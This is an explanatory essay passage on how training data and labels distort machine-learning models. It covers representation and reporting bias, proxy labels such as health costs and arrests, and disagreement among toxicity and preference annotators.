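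No census table gives age by sex for each occupation, so the researchers matched 867 categories to five broad industries. In sales, services and production, women were older than men in every census year examined, but in the pictures the men were older. The comparison is rough, since an industry's average can hide differences between the jobs in it. The age gap between men and women in the pictures was also larger for jobs with higher status and pay, although these correlations were weak, at around 0.1.

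Misjudged ages can't explain the whole pattern, because the researchers also studied photographs of celebrities, whose true ages they could calculate from birth dates and the dates of the pictures. On the film site IMDb, the women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men. Each photograph may accurately record one person, but the collection misrepresents women's ages because younger women appear in it more often. What looks like historical bias can therefore be partly representation bias. It is also statistical bias, because estimates of women's ages based on these pictures would be consistently too low.

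Text showed a similar pattern. In GPT-2 Large, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, social categories more strongly associated with men were also more strongly associated with older age, with a correlation of 0.87 across 3,495 categories. Eight other models, including the much later GPT-4, showed the same pattern. These associations can't be converted into years, so we can't tell from them how wrong a model would be about anyone's age. They also partly predicted real age differences in the census, so they reflected both fact and distortion, as the gender scores for jobs did.

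### What people don't write down

Text can also misrepresent the world even when the writer isn't prejudiced, because people rarely write down what everyone knows. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) calls this mismatch between text and reality reporting bias. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appeared almost four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" fifteen times as often as "was on time". In 2006 the United States had 83 plane crashes and over 100,000 motorcycle crashes, but plane crashes appeared in the text more than twice as often.

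Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons why text misrepresents how common things are. Writers leave out what readers can take for granted, and they choose subjects that interest people. They are more likely to mention a pencil's colour if it is blue than if it is yellow. They may also be more likely to mention a nurse's sex when the nurse is a man, in which case a program that counted such mentions would overestimate the number of male nurses. The choice of subjects misled Cyc, an early attempt to give a computer common sense. It once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because it had information only about famous people from that time.

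Language models inherit some reporting bias from text. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) uses this bias to explain why they are better at ruling out impossible events than at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Impossible events hardly appear in text, but people discuss unusual events at length. The paper notes that reporting bias affects people too. Blind people's beliefs about the usual colours of animals are consistent with how little sighted people say about those colours.

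Larger models may overcome part of the problem. Researchers have often tested for reporting bias using the typical colours of objects. An early test took its "true" colours from Wikipedia, which has reporting bias of its own. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) avoided this by asking people what the typical colours were. Small language models had tended to amplify reporting bias, but in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested much larger models, including GPT-3, and concluded that these could overcome some forms of it.

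Models that combine pictures and text have not improved in the same way. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that captions seldom mention how many things are in a picture, where they are in relation to each other, what is missing or what happened before. They estimated that only 0.1% of captions in LAION, a collection of billions of captioned web images, contained useful information about position, while 3.2% contained the word "black". On tests of these four skills, openly available models scored on average 54 points below people. Larger models, more data and captions translated from other languages did not solve the problem. Better instructions to caption writers helped more. For the same pictures, instructions from two newer projects produced two to three times as many mentions of number and position as those from an older one.

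A model can perhaps infer the usual colour of a banana from many indirect mentions, but it has little evidence for a fact that nearly everyone leaves out. None of these experiments concerned social groups, so they don't establish how much reporting bias distorts what a model learns about nurses or engineers. They do give reason not to treat how often text mentions something as a measure of how often it occurs in the world.

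### How outputs change the record

Suresh and Guttag describe machine learning as a cycle in which decisions influenced by a model change the world that the next dataset records. This challenges the last part of the defence, that a true report does no harm. Guilbeault and colleagues tested one part of such a cycle by randomly assigning 459 American adults to search Google for pictures of either occupations or unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. Both groups then estimated the average age of people in various occupations. Compared with the group that had searched for unrelated things, people who had picked a picture of a woman gave estimates 1.75 years lower, and people who had picked a picture of a man gave estimates 0.64 years higher.

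The participants chose their own pictures, so those who picked a woman may already have thought of the job as a younger person's. The researchers partly allowed for this by using a comparison group that saw no pictures of occupations. In that group, people who thought a job was mostly female also guessed that its workers were about two years younger. The corresponding gap was 0.84 years wider among people who had seen such pictures. Because participants answered right after the search, the experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasts. Delecourt went further in an interview with Walsh, a writer for the University of California, Berkeley, and suggested that such pictures "could be widening gaps in the labor market".

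Language models could affect hiring too. In June 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues used ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) to write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations under men's or women's names. On average, the women on these résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men and had almost a year less experience. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to score the résumés, it gave older applicants higher marks, and age helped men more than women. The extra benefit for men was small, about 0.04 points on a 100-point scale for each year of age, and young women scored higher than young men. A small difference can still matter if an employer interviews only the highest-scoring applicants.

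If employers relied on such scores, they might appoint fewer older women to senior jobs. Later records would then accurately show few older women in those jobs, and the originally distorted link would match reality.

### What it costs to remove a true association

One response is to remove such links from the model. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, who had done much to document them, were sceptical of this. Their case is stronger than the defence above because they don't assume the links are harmless.

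They argue first that "eliminating bias is eliminating information". A model needs to know that most nurses are women to understand the history of nursing, or to explain how a pay rise for nurses would affect the gender pay gap. A medical program that treated breast cancer as equally likely in men and women would be dangerous. A model stripped of every trace of inequality is of little use to people who want to study inequality.

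They also ask who would decide what to remove. Embeddings reflect a greater stigma against mental illness than against physical illness, for example. People may disagree about whether this is a prejudice to correct, and the answer may vary between cultures and change over time. An engineer who edits the model imposes one answer on everyone who uses it. The edit may also fail, since prejudice can return through words that stand in for the ones removed.

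Some researchers would rather leave what a model has learned intact and control its behavior, much as a person can know a stereotype and choose not to act on it. In Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*, Narayanan proposed treating biases "as part of the language" and finding an explicit way to decide which are acceptable.

This argument is persuasive for true associations. A model can retain the fact that most nurses are women without assuming that a particular nurse is a woman. But it gives no reason to keep false ones. If a model treats working women as younger than working men when they are not, correcting the error would make the model more accurate.

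Developers who leave the data alone still decide which text to use, and the associations between words vary from text to text. Garg and colleagues found different associations in different decades. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* applied the word-association test to Wikipedia text in 82 languages and web text in 75, and found stronger gender stereotypes in richer and more individualistic countries. Even Caliskan-Islam and colleagues recommend choosing training text with as little prejudice as possible.

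## When the label measures the wrong thing

Accurate records can also measure the wrong thing, which is one form of measurement bias. For example, a hospital's accounts may be accurate but still be a poor guide to how ill its patients are.

### Constructs and proxies

Creditworthiness, health and teaching skill are constructs, ideas that nobody can observe directly. To put one into a dataset, a developer has to choose a proxy for it, and Suresh and Guttag describe three ways the proxy can fail.

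A label may be too simple. A college that wants to know which applicants will succeed may predict only their grades, although students can succeed in other ways. People may also collect the label differently for different groups. If managers inspect one factory more often than another, they will find more mistakes there even if the workers in both are equally careful. The label may also be less accurate for one group. Medical records show who has been diagnosed rather than who has the disease, and there are racial and gender disparities in diagnosing conditions that involve pain.

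Features can fail in the same ways as labels. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) gives the example of judging job stability by the number of days someone worked in the past three years, which counts against women who took maternity leave.

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue that developers should test a proxy before relying on it, as social scientists do. In their example, errors in heights measured with a ruler roughly cancel out, but errors in heights listed on dating websites don't, because people exaggerate, and men do so more often and by more than women.

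One test of a measure is reliability, meaning that it gives similar results when what it is meant to measure hasn't changed. Many American school districts have scored teachers by changes in their pupils' test results. A New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

The other test is construct validity, the extent to which a measure captures what it is supposed to capture. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects:

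| Aspect | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | A jump from 6 to 96 does not. |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Income leaves out wealth and education, which are also part of social class. |
| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same thing? | One teacher scored badly despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents. |
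| Discriminant | Is it picking up something else? | A measure of social class that matched gender perfectly would be suspect. |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that went unused in building it? | Measured heights should partly predict weights. |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers expect of the construct? | People of lower social class should tend to have worse health. |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Districts fired teachers over doubtful scores. |

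A measure can do well on some of these and badly on others, so validity is a matter of degree.

### Health costs and health needs

In the best-known case of measurement bias, the label was the cost of a patient's care. American hospitals run programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places in these programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used product, which the New York Civil Liberties Union names as Impact Pro.

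The software didn't use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year from a year of their insurance claims. One large hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

Outside researchers rarely learn what a commercial model was trained to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues knew what their model was trained to predict, and also had its inputs, its scores and data on the patients' later health. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. At the score that triggered automatic referral, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Tests also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients to whom the model gave the same scores.

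However, the score predicted cost almost equally well for both groups. Black patients with the median score went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The bias arose because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the researchers suggest other reasons for the gap, including transport, work and childcare, mistrust of doctors, and how doctors treat Black patients.

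A simulation to estimate the effect on referrals replaced White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The share of Black patients among those automatically referred rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

More data would not have solved this. Suppose patients in group A cost $1,000 per illness and patients in group B cost $700, and a programme accepts anyone with a predicted cost of at least $3,500. With four illnesses, a patient from A costs $4,000 and qualifies, while a patient from B costs $2,800 and needs a fifth illness to qualify.

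If the training data include very few people from B, the model may apply A's $1,000 to everyone, and the B patient with four illnesses qualifies. As developers add more people from B, the model can learn to distinguish the groups using other facts in the claims. It then correctly predicts $2,800 for the B patient, who no longer qualifies. The model's decisions have become less fair even though its cost predictions have improved. If the label were the number of illnesses and the cut-off were four, both patients would qualify.

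The example depends on the model being able to tell the groups apart. Ceccon and colleagues found that flipping labels did the most damage in datasets where the features made a person's group easy to guess. In two datasets where the group was hard to guess, even flipping every positive label in the disadvantaged group did not significantly change the gap.

### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. When the label was total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% were Black. The figure was 21.0% with avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays) and 26.7% with active chronic illnesses. Even 26.7% is well below the 46.5% in the simulation, but the simulation used illnesses that patients turned out to have, information no model could have had in advance.

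A hospital that wanted to save money would be less able to identify high-cost patients if it switched from the cost model to the illness model. The patients ranked highest by the illness model accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for those ranked highest by the cost model.

Doctors made the final decisions about most patients, so they could in principle have corrected the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised that share to 26.9%.

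The maker confirmed the problem by repeating the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers called this a first step and hoped the company would build further improvements into a later version.

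### Cost-based software since 2019

Later research supports the change of label. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) measured how differently a model learns about two groups. With total cost as the label, it found a clear difference between Black and White high-risk patients. With chronic illnesses as the label, that difference was no longer statistically significant, although differences remained among lower-risk patients.

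Milliman, another company that sells software for predicting health risks, then used Medicare records to check its own models for the same bias. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024), a set of recommendations for people who publish health data, cites the use of cost as a stand-in for need as an example of how labels can rest on proxies.

But past spending still influences who gets care. Optum, the company behind Impact Pro, now promotes a platform that uses "utilization patterns" among other signals to identify who needs support. These patterns reflect the care people received, so they can understate need for the same reason costs do.

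The US government also uses past spending to decide how much to pay private insurers for covering older people. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* (2025) tested ways to correct those payments while keeping cost as the label. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025), a trade publication, the study used claims from more than 4.3 million people. The researchers either built targets for fair spending on certain racial and ethnic groups into the payment formula or adjusted the payments afterwards, and both methods require someone to decide what fair spending would be.

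American lawyers say a rule has a disparate impact when it harms a racial group without mentioning race, and the cost-based score is a clear example. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) explains that the federal health department has stopped using disparate impact to establish discrimination under Title VI, the law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. Hospitals can still fix their labels, but they now have less legal reason to check them for bias.

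### Arrests as a measure of crime

American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe, defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Arrest records omit crimes the police never discover and include people who did nothing wrong.

These errors don't affect everyone equally. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites research finding that Seattle police, by concentrating in certain areas, arrested Black people who delivered drugs at a higher rate than white people who did the same. In another study, researchers estimated speeding from the movement of mobile phones and found that drivers in some neighbourhoods got more tickets than others for the same amount of speeding.

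In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating implied the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true. If the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ, an imperfect score can't satisfy both standards.

Both sides in this dispute used new arrests to decide who had reoffended, so their tests shared any bias in the arrest records. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) describes this danger for proxy labels in general. Jacobs and Wallach add that agreement between COMPAS and another score based on arrests would be falsely reassuring.

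### Missing outcomes and feedback

Sometimes a label is accurate but exists only for people who were selected. A lender sees whether people repay only after lending to them, and an employer sees how well people work only after hiring them. Researchers call these selective labels.

Suppose loan officers approve 100 of 1,000 applicants, partly on impressions they never write down, and 90 of the 100 repay. A model trained on those 100 will predict that rejected applicants with similar records would also repay nine times in ten. That prediction is too optimistic if the officers noticed real warning signs, and about right if they rejected people arbitrarily. The lender can't tell which from its own records. It could find out by lending to a small random sample of people it would normally refuse, though some of those loans would go bad.

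*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) studies selective labels with simulated patient outcomes. Older patients are at higher risk, but the researchers make these patients' outcomes increasingly unlikely to appear in the data while keeping the total number of labels about the same. A hospital could therefore have many labels and still know little about the patients at greatest risk.

Decisions can also determine where the next data come from. For example, two neighbourhoods might have the same amount of crime, but six police patrols in the first and four in the second. If each patrol makes five arrests a year, police will record 30 arrests in the first and 20 in the second. A program that allocates patrols in proportion to arrests will send six and four again, so the imbalance continues. If the police instead move one patrol each year to the neighbourhood with more arrests, the next count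 is 35 to 15. After four years, all ten patrols are in the first neighbourhood and the second has no recorded crime.

Retraining the program every year wouldn't correct this, because each new batch of data reflects the last decision about where to patrol. The police would need evidence that doesn't depend on their patrols, like the phone data on speeding.

### When extra information makes predictions worse

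Developers often give a model every feature they have, expecting it to ignore the useless ones. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that this can make the model's predictions worse when the label is biased.

Suppose two people have each been arrested twice. Police make an arrest for half of all offences in the first person's neighbourhood and a fifth in the second's, so we can estimate from their records that they committed about four and ten offences respectively. Some of that difference is luck, so the best forecast for each person lies between their own past and the average. If the average is seven, a reasonable forecast is 5.5 offences for the first person and 8.5 for the second. At their neighbourhoods' arrest rates, that would lead to 2.75 arrests for the first and 1.7 for the second. A model that predicts arrests without information about the neighbourhood would rate the two people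 equally. Given the neighbourhood, it will rate the first person as the greater risk, although the second is likely to commit more crimes.

The general rule concerns a feature *Z*, the true outcome *Y*, the recorded label *Y′* and the other features *X*. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. If the model's predictions are linear in *Z*, leaving *Z* out improves its predictions of *Y* when, on average,

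*Cov(Z, Y | X) and Cov(Z, Y′ | X) have opposite signs.*

The bar means the comparison is among people who are alike on the other features. Leaving *Z* out also helps if *Z* has no such relationship with *Y* but does affect the model's predictions. If the label differs from the truth only by random noise, the usual advice that more information helps generally holds.

But developers rarely know *Y*. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had records of 25,918 felony arrests, including later arrests, but had to simulate who actually committed further crimes. Leaving out location improved the predictions if they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than similar people elsewhere, but made them worse if they assumed these people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

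The health data offered a better test because they included later illness as well as cost. The researchers used an artificial version of the data, released to protect patients' privacy. They trained one model to predict cost from 150 features and another from 128, leaving out past costs and demographic facts. At every programme size, the model with fewer features found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it selected more Black patients.

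In a follow-up, *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) offer a way to choose the features. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme, treated the admissions officers' scores as the truth, and then added a bias that raised men's scores and lowered women's. A model trained on embeddings of the application documents reproduced the bias. When the added bias was largest, the model ranked almost no women in the top fifth of applicants. Even with names, pronouns and similar clues removed, a second model could still predict gender with an AUC of 0.81.

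So they worked with admissions staff to list 396 things that mattered, such as coursework and work experience, and had a language model score each application on them. A model trained only on these scores showed almost no gender bias and chose the strongest class. Adding the document embeddings improved its predictions of the biased scores but worsened its predictions of the original ones. The test somewhat favours the list, because the staff who helped write it work in the same office that produced the "true" scores. The method is also limited when the bias involves something on the list. When the added bias rewarded certain degree subjects, which were listed, the quality of the chosen class fell as the bias grew.

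Removing race or gender from a model does not always help. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024), the faulty record was a feature, family history of disease, which was less complete for Black patients. A model without race underestimated their risk. When race was added, Black people made up 74.4% of the half of patients rated most at risk, up from 66.1%.

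### When no better label exists

If developers say they use a proxy because they have nothing better, that claim needs checking. In Obermeyer's case, the hospital's records already included diagnoses. But diagnoses are proxies too, and if doctors miss more illnesses in Black patients, a model that counts diagnosed illnesses will still underestimate those patients' needs. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* warns that its estimates of racial disparities are probably too low for this reason.

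An imperfect label can be improved. *Redesigning Medicaid frailty algorithms* (2026) examined how Medicaid programmes, which insure Americans on low incomes, identify medically frail adults. The existing methods missed most adults with functional disabilities, and missed Native American, Black and rural people more often than others. A redesigned method accepted more diagnoses, used records shared between providers and no longer required a doctor's certificate. It identified more people in every group and narrowed the racial gaps.

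When the true label is expensive to collect, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting it for a small sample, which may be too little to train a model but enough to show which features to leave out. When nobody can collect it, they recommend testing whether the decision changes under a range of plausible assumptions. It did change in their simulation of reoffending, so the exercise identified the assumptions people would need to agree on but not which ones were correct.

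Jacobs and Wallach argue that people should not use a measure if its consequences would compromise values they want to uphold. On that view, the lack of a better label than arrests may be a reason not to build software that helps decide who stays in jail before trial. But the bad measurement would remain without the software, because the judge would still have the defendant's arrest record.

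## Human judgements as labels

Hospital costs and arrests are recorded events, but whether a social media post is toxic or a chatbot's answer is helpful is a matter of judgement. Developers label qualities like these by asking people, so the labels depend on whom they ask and how they combine the answers.

### How votes become "ground truth"

Developers usually start with guidelines that define the category, then recruit annotators, the people who assign the labels, often through a website that offers small paid tasks. Several annotators rate each item, and the most common answer becomes its label. Researchers call these labels "ground truth" and judge a model by whether it matches them, so a model that agrees with the minority of annotators is counted as wrong.

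In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk sort posts about the 2024 American election into categories such as hate speech and satire. They accepted only workers who lived in the United States, had completed over 1,000 tasks and had an approval rate above 95%. Such conditions help find careful workers but don't produce a cross-section of the public. Of the 34 participants, 24 were men and none was under 25.

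Developers usually check labels by measuring how far annotators agree beyond chance. For two annotators, a common score is

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

Suppose two annotators each call 10% of posts toxic. If they labelled at random, they would agree on 82% of posts, with both choosing "benign" for 81% and "toxic" for 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, they exceed chance by 9 percentage points out of a possible 18, so kappa is 0.5. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure for any number of annotators. Researchers often treat 0.8 as high, but three widely used sets of ratings for toxicity, offensiveness and chatbot safety score between 0.24 and 0.29.

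*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) attributes disagreement between annotators to the data, the task and the annotators themselves. The text may be ambiguous or the guidelines unclear. Annotators may be tired, or they may hold different views. For example, their politics can affect how toxic they find African American English. In research the paper cites, annotators gave inconsistent answers about a quarter of the time. A majority vote is a good way to remove random mistakes, but it also removes minority opinions.

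Suppose two thirds of people outside a group would call a post about that group toxic, and no member of the group would. A panel of nine outsiders and one insider would label the post "toxic" by 6 votes to 4, while a panel of six outsiders and six insiders would label it "benign" by 8 votes to 4. The label changes only because the mix of people recruited changes. "Toxic" wins whenever outsiders make up more than three quarters of the panel, because two thirds of three quarters is exactly half. Enlarging the first panel to 90 outsiders and 10 insiders would not change the result, since the vote would be 60 to 40.

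Some developers use a more elaborate method from 1979 that estimates how often each annotator is wrong and gives less weight to the unreliable ones. But it still assumes that each item has one true answer, so an insider who kept disagreeing with nine outsiders would look unreliable, and her vote would count for even less.

### When insiders and outsiders disagree

Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, measured how often the two sides differ. They took 2,520 statements about eight groups from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated text about minorities. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write comments to go before and after the statements. This added 4,302 versions, for a total of 6,822 posts. The posts are synthetic, so the results may not carry over exactly to what people write online.

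The researchers recruited 828 annotators in the United States. Each post received about six ratings, half from members of the group it was about and half from outsiders. Annotators rated how toxic the post would be to that group on a scale from 1 to 5, and scores above 3 counted as toxic.

Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Overall, outsiders more often saw harm where insiders saw none than missed harm that insiders saw. This pattern held for posts about women, LGBTQ+ people, Jewish people and Black people, but outsiders more often missed harm in posts about Asian people. The two kinds of disagreement were more balanced for posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people. A developer therefore can't fix outsiders' labels with a single adjustment, such as lowering all their scores.

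Some of this disagreement would occur even if group membership made no difference, because each panel has only three people. If everyone has a 20% chance of calling a certain post toxic, two separate panels of three will reach different majorities about 19% of the time. Chance is a poor explanation for why the disagreements run in consistent directions, though. Group membership probably matters, but less than the 27.5% figure suggests.

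Suvarna and colleagues also tested how the choice of labels affects a model. They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and scored it against the insiders' labels on 669 test posts. Its accuracy was 64.3% before training on these data. Training on outsiders' labels raised this to 72.3%, training on a majority vote of a balanced panel of both groups to 74.9%, and training on insiders' labels to 75.2%. Most of the gain came from having any human labels for such posts. Training on insiders' labels gave only about two more correct answers than training on the combined ones, even though the model was scored against insiders' labels.

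### Why an annotator's traits may predict little

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, came to a seemingly different conclusion. They analysed four datasets of ratings for hate speech, toxicity and offensiveness, using multilevel models. In simplified form, such a model treats each rating as a sum:

*rating = average + post + annotator + traits + wording + (traits × wording)*

The "post" term accounts for some posts getting higher ratings from everyone, and the "annotator" term accounts for some people rating every post more strictly. The last term, an interaction, accounts for certain kinds of people reacting differently to certain kinds of wording.

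Including an annotator term can change the result. In POPQUORN, one of the four datasets, 262 people gave 13,036 ratings of offensiveness, or about 50 each. An analysis without the term treats each rating as separate evidence about the effects of age or gender, so a few strict older annotators can make older people in general look strict. A model with the term accounts for the fact that those ratings come from only a few people. An earlier analysis of POPQUORN had found that annotators' traits mattered, and Maurer and colleagues think this difference in method may explain why they didn't find the same.

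In POPQUORN and in a hate speech dataset, no annotator trait had a clear effect by itself. Of the 22 clear effects, 16 came from wording alone, such as the number of hateful or negative words. Most of the others were interactions between traits and wording. In POPQUORN, for example, hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings. One effect, in the hate speech data, combined two traits. Older annotators gave lower ratings than younger ones among conservatives, but higher ratings among liberals.

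Traits mattered by themselves in the other two datasets, but they weren't the usual demographic ones. In one, the trait was how much annotators valued protecting the vulnerable. In the other, the consistent effects came from annotators' opinions of the particular post, such as whether a site should remove it, which is almost the same question as how toxic it is.

These findings are compatible with *ModelCitizens* because the researchers measured different things. Suvarna and colleagues compared people's reactions to posts about their own group with outsiders' reactions to the same posts. When Maurer and colleagues measured a trait's effect by itself, they measured its average effect across all posts. If 5% of posts contain sexist slurs, and women rate those posts one point higher than men do but rate all other posts the same, women's average rating will be only 0.05 points higher. Effects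 can also cancel out, as when outsiders are harsher than insiders about posts on one group and more lenient about posts on another. Interactions can reveal such patterns, and Maurer and colleagues found a hint that women may rate posts with slurs related to prostitution higher than men do.

The statistical methods also widen the gap between the results. Maurer and colleagues used a strict method that shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero, so the lack of a clear effect doesn't prove that there is none. Suvarna and colleagues used a significance test that treats every rating as separate evidence. Each annotator gave nearly 50 ratings, so the test may overstate how certain the group differences are.

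Another way to find out how much traits matter is to test whether they help predict a person's ratings. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) combined five datasets with 147,297 ratings from 2,614 American annotators, and trained a language model to predict each person's rating of a text. Some versions of the model were given only the text, while others were also given the annotator's traits (age, gender, race and education), an identification number, or both.

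Demographic facts slightly improved the predictions for annotators whose other ratings had appeared in training. Giving the model each annotator's identification number improved them much more, and adding the facts to the number made no real difference. Neither helped with new annotators. The facts had mainly helped with people who had a unique combination of traits, because the combination worked like an identification number. There was no consistent gain for people with common combinations. The model had learned the habits of particular people and little about how women or older people rate texts.

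In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) made better use of demographic facts by designing a model around them. The model contains several smaller networks, and the annotator's traits partly determine which ones are used. On a toxicity dataset with over 17,000 annotators, it outperformed the alternatives for every demographic group, and it generally did well where annotators disagreed most. But it also learned each annotator's rating habits, and many annotators in the tests had appeared in training. The results suggest that group patterns exist in some datasets, but they don't show that demographic facts alone can predict how a new annotator will rate something.

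### Disagreement inside a community

Even a panel of insiders may disagree, for example about reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use themselves, often to express pride or friendship. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied three slurs, one reclaimed by Black people, one by LGBTQIA+ people and one by women. They selected 100 texts for each slur and had 21 members of these communities rate them.

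Annotators judged whether a moderation program should report each text as hate speech, first assuming that the author belonged to the group and then that the author did not. When they assumed the author was a member, their agreement (alpha) was between 0.17 and 0.20, depending on the slur. They agreed somewhat more about whether the slur was derogatory (0.19 to 0.33). Some disagreements came from differences in what annotators knew. One post mentioned women wanting a "lemonade moment", which one annotator took as a reference to Beyoncé and another as nonsense.

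The annotators came from networks for AI researchers, and there were only six to nine for each slur, so we can't use their scores to measure how divided the wider communities are. Chance and colleagues did not aim for a representative sample, but their study does show that a developer can recruit a handful of a community's members and still not get the community's view.

They also compared the ratings with scores from Perspective API, a widely used moderation tool. For texts containing the n-word, they measured the average gap between the tool's score and the share of annotators who would report the text. The gap was 0.14 when annotators assumed the author was not Black and 0.42 when they assumed the author was Black. In effect, the tool scores these texts as if their authors were not Black, so Black people who use the word among themselves risk having harmless posts removed.

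### What to do about disagreement

One remedy is to recruit annotators from the group that a post concerns. Maurer and colleagues suggest focusing this effort where it matters most, for example by having many women of different backgrounds rate posts with slurs aimed at women. Less controversial posts may not need such a panel. But finding enough people can be hard. *ModelCitizens* covers only eight of the 13 groups in ToxiGen, partly because it selected groups with many members on the recruitment site. Xu and Jurgens also warn that collecting demographic data risks annotators' privacy and may encourage developers to treat everyone in a group as the same.

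Developers can also keep all the ratings, which researchers call disaggregated labels, instead of reducing them to one label. In the earlier example, the record would show that six of nine outsiders called the post toxic and the one insider did not. A model can then learn to predict what share of people would object, or how a particular panel would vote. Orlikowski and colleagues found that models given annotators' identification numbers were better at reproducing the spread of opinion on divisive texts.

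Even when a dataset keeps each annotator's rating, a moderator still has to decide whether to remove a post. A model might predict, for example, that 30% of all users but 80% of a small minority would find it toxic. A simple majority vote makes this decision by counting every annotator equally and setting the threshold at half, often without anyone having considered the alternatives. Disaggregated data also cost more, because predicting a spread of opinion takes more ratings per post. Some of the ratings are careless and can be hard to tell from sincere dissent, and few datasets include information about who the annotators were.

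Tighter guidelines can remove disagreement that has nothing to do with values. "Is this post toxic?" could mean toxic to the annotator, to the group the post mentions or to most readers, and a clearer question avoids the confusion. But guidelines can also create agreement by requiring annotators to apply a particular opinion. If the rule is that every slur is hateful, careful annotators will agree almost perfectly and mislabel every reclaimed use. In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, the labels will then be reliable but not valid. Clearer questions don't always help. Chance and colleagues told annotators what to assume about the text's author and still found little agreement, although they had given the annotators no training.

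Keeping all the ratings is the safest of these choices, because researchers can still calculate the majority later without losing the individual votes. Recruiting insiders is still necessary, however, since one insider's vote out of ten is little evidence of what insiders think.

### Preference labels for chatbots

Chatbot developers face the same problem on a larger scale. In post-training, people rate or compare a chatbot's answers, and developers use these preference labels to train a reward model, which scores new answers. They then train the chatbot to earn high scores. Suppose 60% of raters prefer blunt answers and 40% prefer gentle ones. If the reward model has no information about who is asking, it will tend to score blunt answers higher, and the chatbot will learn to be blunt with everyone.

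PRISM, a dataset from late 2023, was an attempt to collect preferences from a wider range of people and record who they were. *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study of personalised chatbots, describes the method. Each of the 1,500 participants wrote an opening message and saw answers from up to four of 21 models. They rated each answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers converted to a score from 1 to 100. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model. For the United States and Britain, the researchers recruited samples that matched the census by age, gender and ethnicity.

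The researchers asked participants for six conversations. Some had no set subject, while others were about the participant's values or something controversial in their community (*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, 2026). The dataset contains 8,011 conversations, and *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) notes that each was rated by the person who started it. This avoids a majority vote, and people are well placed to judge answers to their own questions, but it makes groups harder to compare. If two groups give different ratings, they may have different tastes or may have asked about different things.

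PRISM's global coverage is also limited. The participants analysed in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) were born in 75 countries but lived in only 35. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), which also uses PRISM, notes that they were all English-speaking online workers and that few came from the Global South. It calls PRISM more representative than many datasets of its kind but far from representative enough.

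### Models as annotators

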